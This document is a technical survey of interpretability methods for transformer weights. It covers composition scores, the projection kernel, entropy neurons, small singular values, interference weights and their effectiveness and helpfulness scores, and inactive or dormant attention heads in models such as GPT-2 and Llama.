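### How strongly two heads connect

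A later head can use an earlier head's output only if it reads some of the directions that the earlier head writes to. Elhage and colleagues measured this with what later papers call the composition score. If $A$ is the earlier head's output-value matrix and $B$ is a matrix of the later head, the score is

$$\text{CS}(B, A) = \frac{\|BA\|_F}{\|B\|_F\,\|A\|_F}.$$

Choosing $B = W_{QK}$ measures the effect on the later head's keys, $B = W_{QK}^\top$ the effect on its queries, and $B = W_{OV}$ the effect on its values. The score lies between 0 and 1. If two matrices have random orientations in $d$ dimensions, its square averages $1/d$, so the chance level for GPT-2 small is about 0.036. A head whose output scores low against everything downstream looks removable. (Researchers also multiply matrices in this way to find the virtual weight between two individual units.)

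The score gives most weight to the strongest directions. Suppose an earlier head writes along two directions with strengths 10 and 1. A later head that reads them with strengths 10 and 1 scores 0.99, while one that reads them with strengths 1 and 10 scores 0.14, even though both read exactly the directions the earlier head writes.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, propose a score that ignores strength. They take the space of all directions that the earlier head's $W_O$ can write to, and the space that the later head's $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ can read. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two spaces, the projection kernel is

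$$\text{PK} = \|U^\top U'\|_F^2 = \sum_i \cos^2\theta_i,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the spaces. These are the angles one gets by pairing the two closest directions, then the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on. If two spaces share ten dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular, the kernel is 10. In the example with strengths 10 and 1, it is 2 for both later heads.

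Changing the basis inside a head doesn't alter these spaces, so it doesn't alter the kernel either. Yamagiwa and colleagues also object that the composition score changes when the basis of the stream between two heads changes. This seems a weaker point, because the kernel can change too, and layer normalisation rules out most changes of this kind in a real transformer. A drawback of the kernel is that a direction a head hardly uses counts as much as its strongest one, so a high value shows that two heads could communicate but not how much they do.

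In GPT-2 small each space has 64 dimensions, so the kernel has a maximum of 64. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive a formula for random spaces, which gives a mean of $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ and a standard deviation of about 0.11. They warn against using the formula for significance tests, because even the weight pairings closest to random have a noticeably different spread.

To compare the scores, they used each one to rank all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small. They then checked whether the top of each ranking contained the 36 heads, out of 144, that they had labelled with roles known from Wang and colleagues' name-completion task. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be roughly 0.25 for a random one, because a quarter of the heads have labels. The simplified composition score applies the formula directly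 to $W_O$ and the later head's $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$. Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity are older measures of how similar two matrices are.

| Score | Output to query | Output to key | Output to value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Simplified composition score | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
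| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

The kernel did best for queries and keys but not for values. The composition score was barely better than chance on average. The kernel also beat the composition score in two other small models, averaging 0.268 against 0.141 in BLOOM-560M and 0.251 against 0.190 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

However, the labels come mostly from one task, and a head without a label may be essential for another. The composition score may therefore be detecting real connections that the labels don't cover. Across all pairs, the two scores agree fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% of either score, the correlations range from −0.25 to 0.19, although selecting pairs for high scores would weaken the correlation anyway.

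Two heads can be connected even if the kernel value between them is low. Wang and colleagues found that heads which detect a repeated name influence the "S-Inhibition" heads, which steer the model away from that name. Yet the kernel between the detecting heads' outputs and the S-Inhibition heads' keys is small. The kernel also ignores MLP layers, through which one head can affect another.

A high value also doesn't show that a head is necessary. One head in GPT-2 small, L4H7, overlaps strongly with many heads before and after it, but Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it mostly attends to its own position. It may only pass on information that the residual stream already carries, and they do not settle how much it adds.

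Comparing weights of the same type, such as the query matrices of two heads, is more relevant to finding substitutable heads. Heads with the same role tended to overlap more. On average, a pair with a shared role had about an 81% chance of scoring above a pair without one. But pairs with a shared role are so rare that the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.047, so someone working down a list of pairs ranked by overlap would mostly find heads with different roles.

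### Large neurons that seem to write to nothing

The last layer of GPT-2 small contains a few neurons on which the scores contradict each other. Their outgoing weights are unusually large, but they have little direct effect on the logits, the scores for each possible next token that the model converts into probabilities. The model computes the logits by multiplying the final stream vector by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$. Stolfo and colleagues measure a neuron's direct effect by

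$$\text{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}}) = \text{Var}\left(\frac{W_U w_{\text{out}}}{\|W_U\|\,\|w_{\text{out}}\|}\right),$$

where $\|W_U\|$ stands for a separate norm for each token and the variance runs over all tokens. A low value means that the neuron pushes all logits by nearly the same amount, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged.

A researcher who looked only at this score would discard these neurons. Stolfo and colleagues took the large norms as a hint that the neurons did something else, since the usual penalty on large weights should have shrunk the weights of useless neurons.

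The singular values of $W_U$ drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th of 768, so the logits hardly depend on about a dozen directions in the stream. The neurons write almost exclusively to these directions. This barely changes the logits directly, but it lengthens the stream vector, so the final normalisation layer divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink. Suppose two tokens have logits of 4 and 0, and so probabilities of 98% and 2%. If the divisor doubles, the logits become 2 and 0 and the probabilities become 88% and 12%, so the ranking is the same but the model is less confident. Earlier work had named these units entropy neurons, after the entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens.

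Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation on 25,600 tokens of web text. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and recorded the mean absolute change in the loss, which they call the total effect. They then repeated this with the normalisation layer's divisor held at its original value to get the direct effect. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it.

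About 80% of the effect passed through normalisation in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, measured as one minus the ratio of direct to total effect. The share was only 30 to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models, so the mechanism explains less of the effect there. Dropout, which randomly switches off values during training, may contribute to the difference. In a comparison of two versions of Pythia 160M that were otherwise identical, the smallest singular values of $W_U$ were markedly lower in the version trained with dropout.

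When GPT-2 small reads 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens again, it predicts the second copy with great confidence, and one entropy neuron becomes much more active there. Limiting the neuron's activation to its average on the first copy reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70%, and by up to 20% on naturally occurring repetitions. The neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

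Ablating entropy neurons rarely changes the model's predicted token, so a test that recorded only that token would count them as redundant. In LLaMA2 7B, too, ablating them changed the entropy of the output distribution but had minimal effect on the predicted token.

The corresponding pieces of $W_U$ are close to redundant, because their singular values are already so near zero that setting them to zero would barely change the logits. But the neurons that write to those directions are still necessary, because the normalisation layer computes the stream's size before $W_U$ acts on it.

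Cancedda (2024) found that signals along the singular vectors with the smallest singular values are responsible for attention sinks, tokens that draw attention from many other tokens. Removing large parts of the embedding spectrum did little damage to the model's predictions as long as the attention sinks remained.

### Small singular values that matter

Staats and colleagues looked for the same kind of mistake throughout the network. They compared the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law. As expected, many matrices had singular values above the range the law predicts for random matrices. Some, including the MLP matrices of Pythia, also had values below it. This is possible because a random matrix that is not square has no singular values near zero, so training can make a direction distinguishable from random by shrinking its singular value.

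In one BERT matrix, each vector belonging to these small values had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some principal direction of the layer's activations, compared with roughly 0.1 by chance. Vectors from the random-looking middle of the spectrum overlapped much less with these directions.

To test whether the small values matter, the researchers sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix and divided them into ten equal groups. They then set one group to zero in all matrices of one type, such as all query matrices, and recorded the increase in perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Removing the largest tenth always did the most harm. In the query, key and value matrices, the harm decreased steadily from the largest tenth to the smallest. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth, which a method that prunes by singular value would remove first, did more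 harm than removing a tenth from the middle.

*Small Singular Values Matter* also reports fine-tuning BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of singular values before fine-tuning changed the final accuracy by no more than the variation between random seeds, but removing them afterwards made accuracy drop sharply. The abstract of the final version adds that, after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum.

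Staats and colleagues conclude that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning. They use this to explain why Hsu and colleagues (2022), who pruned after fine-tuning, found small values essential, while others who pruned without fine-tuning saw performance improve. But of the two BERT experiments, only the one that removed the values before fine-tuning gave the model a chance to compensate for the loss. The results would look similar if the small values had mattered all along but were easy to replace. The Pythia results show that some of them matter even without fine-tuning.

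*Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a personal project without peer review, reports that the smallest singular values in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, were critical early in fine-tuning but became less important with longer training.

*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) reports a case where removing small singular values helps. It decomposes the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, $\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}$, rather than the weights themselves. The researchers tested three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four classification benchmarks. Keeping only the largest pieces of this change made the models rely less on shortcuts, which are features that happen to go with the right answer in the training data. The gap in performance between groups of examples affected by a shortcut shrank by a factor of up to five,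 while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The small pieces therefore had a function, though an unwanted one. The spectrum of $\Delta W$ showed no visible boundary between the useful pieces and the shortcut, and the researchers could tell them apart only by removing pieces and testing the models.

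## Telling weights that matter from large weights that do not

The size of a weight does not reliably indicate whether it matters. In the four-unit network, $h_3$ had the largest outgoing weight but never fired on the data. Transformers can also have large, useless connections between parts that fire often, because a huge number of connections have to pass through the few hundred or few thousand dimensions of the residual stream.

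### Virtual weights

Two parts of a transformer that communicate through the residual stream have no single parameter between them. If the earlier part writes along the vector $w_{\text{out}}$ and the later part reads along $w_{\text{in}}$, the direct effect of one on the other is the virtual weight

$$V = w_{\text{in}} \cdot w_{\text{out}}.$$

If an attention head carries the signal, its matrix goes in the middle: $V = w_{\text{in}}^\top W_{OV}\, w_{\text{out}}$. (The composition score summarises products of this kind for whole heads.)

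Researchers often compute virtual weights between features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in activation space that ideally represents one recognisable property, such as text in French. One way to find features is to train a transcoder, a wide substitute for an MLP layer that predicts the layer's output from its input with only a few units active at a time. Each unit is a feature, with an encoder vector that reads from the residual stream and a decoder vector that writes to it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a version whose features can write to several layers. It computes the virtual weight between two features by summing the earlier feature's decoders for the layers in between, then taking the dot product of that sum with the later feature's encoder.

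Virtual weights don't depend on the input, so a complete table of them would seem to describe how features interact in every context.

### Why shared dimensions create interference

A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions. Networks can represent more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The smallest example has three features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another. Suppose the network should simply pass each feature's value on, and reads each feature along the direction it was written to. The virtual weights are

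$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the three 1s belong to the intended circuit. The other six virtual weights exist because the directions overlap, and researchers call such weights interference weights. If the first feature is 1 and the others are 0, the products are $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, and a ReLU turns this into the correct answer, $(1, 0, 0)$. If the first two features are both 1, the interference weights make the network return $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ instead of $(1, 1, 0)$. A network can still work well despite such errors if features rarely occur together.

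A strong connection can also create spurious ones. According to Chris Olah's note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, the leakage from one connection into another depends on the overlap between their sources multiplied by the overlap between their targets. If these overlaps are 0.5 and 0.4, an intended weight of 10 adds $10 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 2$ to the virtual weight between an unrelated pair of features.

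Overlap can sometimes help. Olah's note mentions that weights can interfere constructively, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes how overlap between correlated features can reinforce the signal. Classifying a virtual weight as interference therefore requires knowing how it affects the network's output.

### A toy model with a known answer

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied a larger version of the three-feature example, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained two copies from different random seeds and compared their virtual weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. A connection that reappears in a second training run is therefore more likely to be real.

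Their second model had 128 features in 16 dimensions and learned to imitate a known, sparse circuit. The real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them. An earlier study of a one-layer language model found the same overlap in the weights of a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text.

The note defines interference in two ways. The first is the difference between each observed weight and the ideal weight the network would have if it had enough dimensions. Under the second, a whole weight is interference if removing it does not increase the loss. If a useful weight is 0.8 and its ideal value is 1, the first definition assigns it an interference of −0.2, while the second counts it as real. Turner and his later co-authors adopted the second.

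Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply, because a model with ten million features has $10^{14}$ pairs. Olah and his co-authors therefore tested four substitutes that need less computation in the second toy model: the size of the weight, its average effect on the target, a version of this average that counts strongly active targets more, and how often the weight has any effect. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The substitutes looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total loss effect they captured than by how many real weights they found, so many of the real weights they missed were presumably unimportant. Olah and his co-authors ask readers to treat all the note's claims as preliminary.

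The usual mathematics for recovering the ideal weights from the observed ones requires each observed weight to be a sum of contributions from the ideal ones. The note gives a counterexample in which a network stores two features as the positive and negative directions of a single dimension and has to double both. Adding the contributions gives a weight of $2 + 2 = 4$, but a weight of 2 already doubles both features. Some methods that split a network's parameters into parts assume the same kind of sum. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that nobody has tested how well these methods separate circuits from interference in a case where the interference is known.

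### Correcting for features that never fire together

In a language model, the simplest sign of interference is a large virtual weight between two features that are never active together. In an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games led to features with no clear relation to games. They then checked all the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, attribute this observation to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the appendix where it was reported attributes it to the 18-layer model.

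Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each virtual weight by a statistic of how the two features fire together. If $a_i$ is the activation of the source and $a_j$ that of the target, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = V_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\big[a_i\,\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. The target-weighted version, TWERA, gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active, because weak activations often have no clear meaning:

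$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}.$$

Suppose a target has activations of 0, 0, 1 and 3 on four tokens. Source A has activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0 and a virtual weight of 5. Source B has activations of 0, 0, 2 and 2 and a virtual weight of 0.5. Source A scores zero on both measures because it is never active at the same time as the target. Source B has an ERA of $0.5 \times 4/4 = 0.5$ and a TWERA of $0.5 \times 2/1 = 1$, so it ranks above source A on both measures even though its weight is ten times smaller.

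For the game feature, sorting by TWERA removed many unrelated connections and kept the sensible ones, such as a link to a feature for ultimate frisbee. But TWERA also gave high scores to some extremely small virtual weights, so it does more than filter out interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that TWERA depends on the dataset that supplies the activations, so it does not reliably measure the weights themselves.

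Both corrections also handle inhibition badly. A strong negative weight may prevent its target from firing whenever the source is active. The two features then never fire together, so the weight scores zero even though it matters. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues did not treat unused negative weights as evidence of interference.

Another solution is to study fewer features at once. When the researchers kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit addition prompts, most of the remaining virtual weights made sense.

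### A transformer with every connection written out

Turner and his co-authors wanted to identify specific interference weights in a transformer trained on English text and code. The model has one layer, four attention heads and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation layers, so each path through the stream is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, added the transcoder's error back separately, and computed every virtual weight. In the table, an input is one of the 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary or one of 1,024 positions.

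| Connection | Size | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Input to logit through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to input (attention scores) | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

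The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN", although none of its three main paths to the output gives "E" the highest score. The direct path from the input gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". All three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total when the model adds the scores.

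The largest virtual weight from the input token "IN" to any logit connects it to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it increases the loss. This example does not depend on the quality of the transcoder, because the weight directly connects an input token to an output token.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output, whether for better or worse. If $a$ is the vector of the weight's contributions to the logits and $p$ is the model's probability for each token, then

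$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where the variance runs over tokens, weighted by $p$, and the average runs over the data. This approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions in nats, the same unit as the loss.

Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and a weight that adds 2 to the second logit, so $a = (0, 2)$. If $p = (0.5, 0.5)$, the mean of $a$ is 1, its variance is 1 and the score is 0.5. If $p = (0.99, 0.01)$, the mean is 0.02, the variance is $0.04 - 0.0004 = 0.0396$ and the score is about 0.02. The same contribution counts for 25 times less when the model already considers the second token very unlikely. (The exact KL divergences are 0.43 and 0.011. The approximation is better for smaller contributions.)

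A weight can be large but ineffective when other paths counteract it. For example, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths push "utions" down in the contexts where "IN" occurs.

A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when one removes it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For a weight that adds $a$ to the logit of a single token $j$, the change at each position is

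$$\Delta\ell = \ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-a})\big) + a\,\mathbf{1}(j \text{ is the next token}).$$

In the two-token example with equal probabilities, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.43 if the second token is correct and lowers it by 0.57 if the first is. The weight therefore helps if the second token is correct more than 28% of the time. A positive weight to a token that is never correct can only raise the loss.

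Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for every virtual weight, using about 537 million tokens. Estimating helpfulness takes much more data, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. They therefore measured it only for selected weights and random samples of weights, using about a billion tokens for the random samples.

The effectiveness and helpfulness scores agree best for the most effective weights. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the least effective had helpfulness close to zero, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. The size of the virtual weight separated helpful weights from harmful ones much less consistently.

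Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible upper-case continuations. Sorting helps only partly with a feature for word endings in French and other European languages. The feature's largest raw weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting moves these down, but some harmful weights remain among the effective ones. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights are already helpful, and sorting hardly changes the list.

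Another feature fires on newlines, mostly in blocks of code declarations. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, which misleadingly suggests that it tracks position. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant input. The most effective and helpful weights include negative ones from other kinds of whitespace, which a search for only large positive weights would miss. Newlines and other whitespace receive similar input from attention when they follow code, and the negative weights stop the feature from firing on the other whitespace.

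### Older scores of the same kind

Effectiveness descends from two older methods for pruning networks. Both approximate the loss near the trained weights. If one changes the weights by $\delta$, the loss changes by about

$$\Delta L \approx g \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, explains that Optimal Brain Damage, published by LeCun and colleagues in 1990, assumes that training has reached a minimum, so that $g = 0$, and ignores all entries of $H$ off the diagonal. Removing weight $w_k$ then costs

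$$s_k = \tfrac12 H_{kk} w_k^2.$$

Optimal Brain Surgeon uses the full Hessian and, as *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removal. Its score is

$$s_k = \frac{w_k^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{kk}}.$$

The difference matters for near-duplicates. Suppose two weights are both 1 and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

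Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a score of 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives each a score of 0.095, because it can raise the remaining weight to 1.9 after removing the other. As the overlap approaches 1, Optimal Brain Surgeon's score approaches 0 and the remaining weight approaches 2. This is the same repair that made one of the twin units $h_1$ and $h_2$ superfluous. *S³* (2026) extends both scores to blocks of weights, so they also apply to larger components.

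For a virtual weight $w$ that leads directly to a logit, effectiveness equals the Optimal Brain Damage score:

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2 p_j(1 - p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source. The expectation is the second derivative of the loss with respect to $w$. Helpfulness also includes the gradient term that Optimal Brain Damage drops. For small contributions,

$$\text{helpfulness} \approx \mathbb{E}\big[a\,(\mathbf{1}(j \text{ is next}) - p_j)\big] + \text{effectiveness}.$$

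Training can change virtual weights only through the matrices that produce them, so it cannot correct each one separately. A positive weight can therefore be harmful if, where it is active, the model predicts token $j$ more often than $j$ occurs. If each virtual weight were a free parameter and training had reached a minimum, the first term would be zero and, to this order of approximation, no weight could be harmful.

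Like Optimal Brain Damage, effectiveness keeps the other weights fixed, so it doesn't detect connections that would become unnecessary if those weights changed to compensate.

### How many weights remain

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the lowest, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats.

| Virtual weights kept | Increase in loss (nats) |
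|---|---|
| 55% | 0.00015 |
| 30% | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest virtual weights first did far more damage overall. With 1% of the weights left, about as many as the original model has parameters, performance was much worse even when the researchers ranked the weights by effectiveness.

They also sampled 7,765 weights to estimate how many are helpful. Of these, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. The first figure is weak evidence by itself, since about half of all weights with negligible effects would come out positive by chance. But tens of percent were still helpful after excluding every weight whose confidence interval included zero. In a model with 331 million virtual weights, that means tens of millions of connections to explain.

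Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.43% of weights contribute 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6% contribute 99%. The first group would contain about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimate rests on only about 190 weights in the sample, and the researchers did not build and test the resulting model. Adding up the effects of individual weights may also poorly predict the effect of removing many weights together.

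One could instead rank components by how they perform in groups. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains such a ranking by repeatedly keeping a random number of components, replacing most of the others' activations with values from another input, and adjusting the ranking to improve the output.

Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would make their model much sparser, and suggest looking for a better set of units. Suppose any of 100 nouns can precede any of 100 verbs. Describing this word by word takes 10,000 connections, but with one unit for nouns and one for verbs it takes 201: 100 into the first unit, one between the units and 100 out of the second. (Another approach is to train models with mostly zero weights from the start.)

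### Limits of the evidence

The experiment used a single-layer model without normalisation, and both scores become harder to compute in larger models. In most transformers, the normalisation divisor varies with the input, so a virtual weight's effect changes with context. A component can also act through the divisor alone, as GPT-2's entropy neurons do. Some of the transcoder's features responded to several unrelated things, and the transcoder did not fully reproduce the MLP layer. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so some of the harmful weights might have shrunk with more training.

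Like any test that removes one part at a time, helpfulness can also underrate connections that substitute for each other.

A harmful virtual weight also does not correspond to a parameter that one could delete. In the example with three features, changing a single −½ to 0 produces a matrix of rank 3, but a product that passes through two dimensions can have rank 2 at most, so no setting of the original weights can remove that connection and leave the others unchanged. A researcher can leave the connection out of an explanation of the network's normal behaviour, but it remains in the network and may affect how the network responds to unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail, and they are not fully convinced that safety research can ignore interference weights.

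## Checking whether a flagged component is active on real inputs

A score computed from the weights describes what a component could do, so to see what it does in practice, researchers run the network on real text and record the length of the vector the component adds to the residual stream at each token.

Recorded activations can show that a judgment based on weights is wrong. A neuron with an outgoing norm of 0.1 looks removable, but it adds a vector of length 5 if its activation reaches 50. A neuron with a large outgoing norm may be removable because it never fires.

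If a component outputs exactly zero at every recorded token, removing it cannot change the network's output on that text. If its output is small but not zero, one has to remove the component and measure the effect, because later layers may amplify that output.

### Why a head with ordinary weights can be inactive

A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, but an attention head has no such threshold. It computes a score for each token it can read, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1. The head outputs the average of the tokens' value vectors (what it would copy from each token), weighted by attention. The head therefore always attends to some token, even when it has nothing useful to copy.

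The head can still output almost nothing if it attends mainly to a token whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose it gives 98% of its attention to a token with a value vector of length 0.1, and the remaining 2% to tokens with value vectors of length 10. Its output then has length at most $0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 10 \approx 0.3$. Such a token is called an attention sink, and in many heads it is the first token of the text.

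A head's weights can have a large norm even if the head outputs nothing on real inputs. The two-dimensional head from the earlier example has $W_V = (1 \;\; 2)$ and an output-value matrix with a norm of 7.07. If a token's stream vector is $(2, -1)$, its value is $1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot (-1) = 0$. If the head attends only to this token, it outputs nothing, although it would copy a lot from most other tokens.

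*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) studied how attention sinks form in a transformer with one layer and one head. The model was trained on sequences of characters that mostly follow the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare. But after three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "ht" is followed by "h". At a trigger, the trained head attends to the preceding character. At the other 61 characters, it attends mostly to the start token, whose value vector is the shortest in the sequence.

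When the researchers set the head's output to zero, copying became worse than random guessing, but the other predictions did not change. When they zeroed the MLP layer instead, the other predictions became almost random, while copying stayed well above chance. The head therefore affects the predictions at three characters and is dormant at the rest.

Guo and colleagues explain the sink by two effects that reinforce each other. Where the MLP layer already predicts the next character well, anything the head copies from ordinary characters makes the prediction worse, so training moves attention to the token with the smallest value vector. Once that token receives most of the attention, what remains of its value vector harms the prediction more, so training shrinks it further. In a simplified version of the model, they prove that the start token's attention score grows like $\tfrac12 \ln t$ with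 training time $t$.

The explanation predicts that sinks will not form if attention weights don't have to add up to 1. The researchers confirmed this in the toy model by replacing softmax with ReLU. They also tracked the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo through training, measuring its attention on one short prompt. In layer 24, the share of attention on the sink tokens rose above 90%, and the value vectors of those tokens shrank.

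### A head that matters for code but not for prose

A head can be dormant on some kinds of text and active on others. Guo and colleagues describe head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, which attends mostly to a sink on Wikipedia articles but not on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero substantially increased the model's loss on the code but had minimal effect on the articles.

Someone who tested this head only on Wikipedia would have found that its output was near zero and that ablating it did no harm, and might have deleted it. The head resembles unit $h_3$ in the four-unit network, which is inactive on all the available data but necessary above 10. But code is an ordinary input for a language model, so deleting the head would affect normal use.

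Guo and colleagues chose the head because it is easy to state when it switches between active and dormant. They report that many other heads also switch, some under less obvious conditions.

### How many heads are inactive at once

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared several ways of detecting inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. They used six scores:

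| Score | A head counts as inactive if |
|---|---|
| First-token attention | it gives the first token a large share of its attention, on average |
| Attention entropy | its attention is concentrated on a few tokens |
| First-token value norm | the first token's value vector is short |
| Average value norm | the value vectors are short, on average |
| Last-token output norm | its output at the last token is short |
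| Average output norm | its outputs are short, on average over all tokens |

They also divided each score by its average over the heads in the same layer, which made 12 scores in total. If four heads in a layer have average output norms of 1, 5, 6 and 8, the layer's average is 5 and the relative scores are 0.2, 1, 1.2 and 1.6. A threshold of 0.45 would flag only the first head. Dividing by the average helps because typical sizes vary between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1 can be among the longest in the first layer and among the shortest in the last.

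To test the flags, the researchers ran each model on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For each question they computed the scores, set the outputs of all flagged heads to zero, and recorded the model's answer. They then varied the threshold to find how many heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's.

The average across the 14 models was 12.2% of heads, compared with 4.6% when they flagged heads by first-token attention alone. The average output norm relative to the layer was the best score for 8 of the models and in the top three for 13. Two smaller tests, on questions about everyday physics (PIQA) and on resolving pronouns (WinoGrande), gave higher figures:

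| Benchmark | Heads zeroed using first-token attention | Heads zeroed using the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| WinoGrande | 6.9% | 14.5% |
| PIQA | 10.0% | 21.4% |

For each model, the right-hand column shows the result for the best of eleven scores, chosen on the same benchmark. A single score fixed in advance would probably identify fewer heads. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the relative output norm identified 7.3% of heads on MMLU, while the best score identified 8.8%.

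First-token attention did worst on the OLMo-2 models, where it found 0.4% to 2.1% of heads on MMLU, while the relative output norm found 8% to 21%. These models tend to have another attention sink besides the first token. If a head splits its attention equally between the first token and another sink, and both have near-zero value vectors, the head outputs almost nothing even though its first-token attention is only 50%.

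A high first-token score can also be wrong, because the small share of attention on other tokens may still carry a large vector. The gap of 7.6 percentage points between the two methods on MMLU is a difference between totals, so the output norm, which found more heads, may not have flagged every head that first-token attention did. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set every score to flag about a tenth of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, no two scores flagged the same set. For the pair that agreed most, 58% of the heads flagged by either score were flagged by both.

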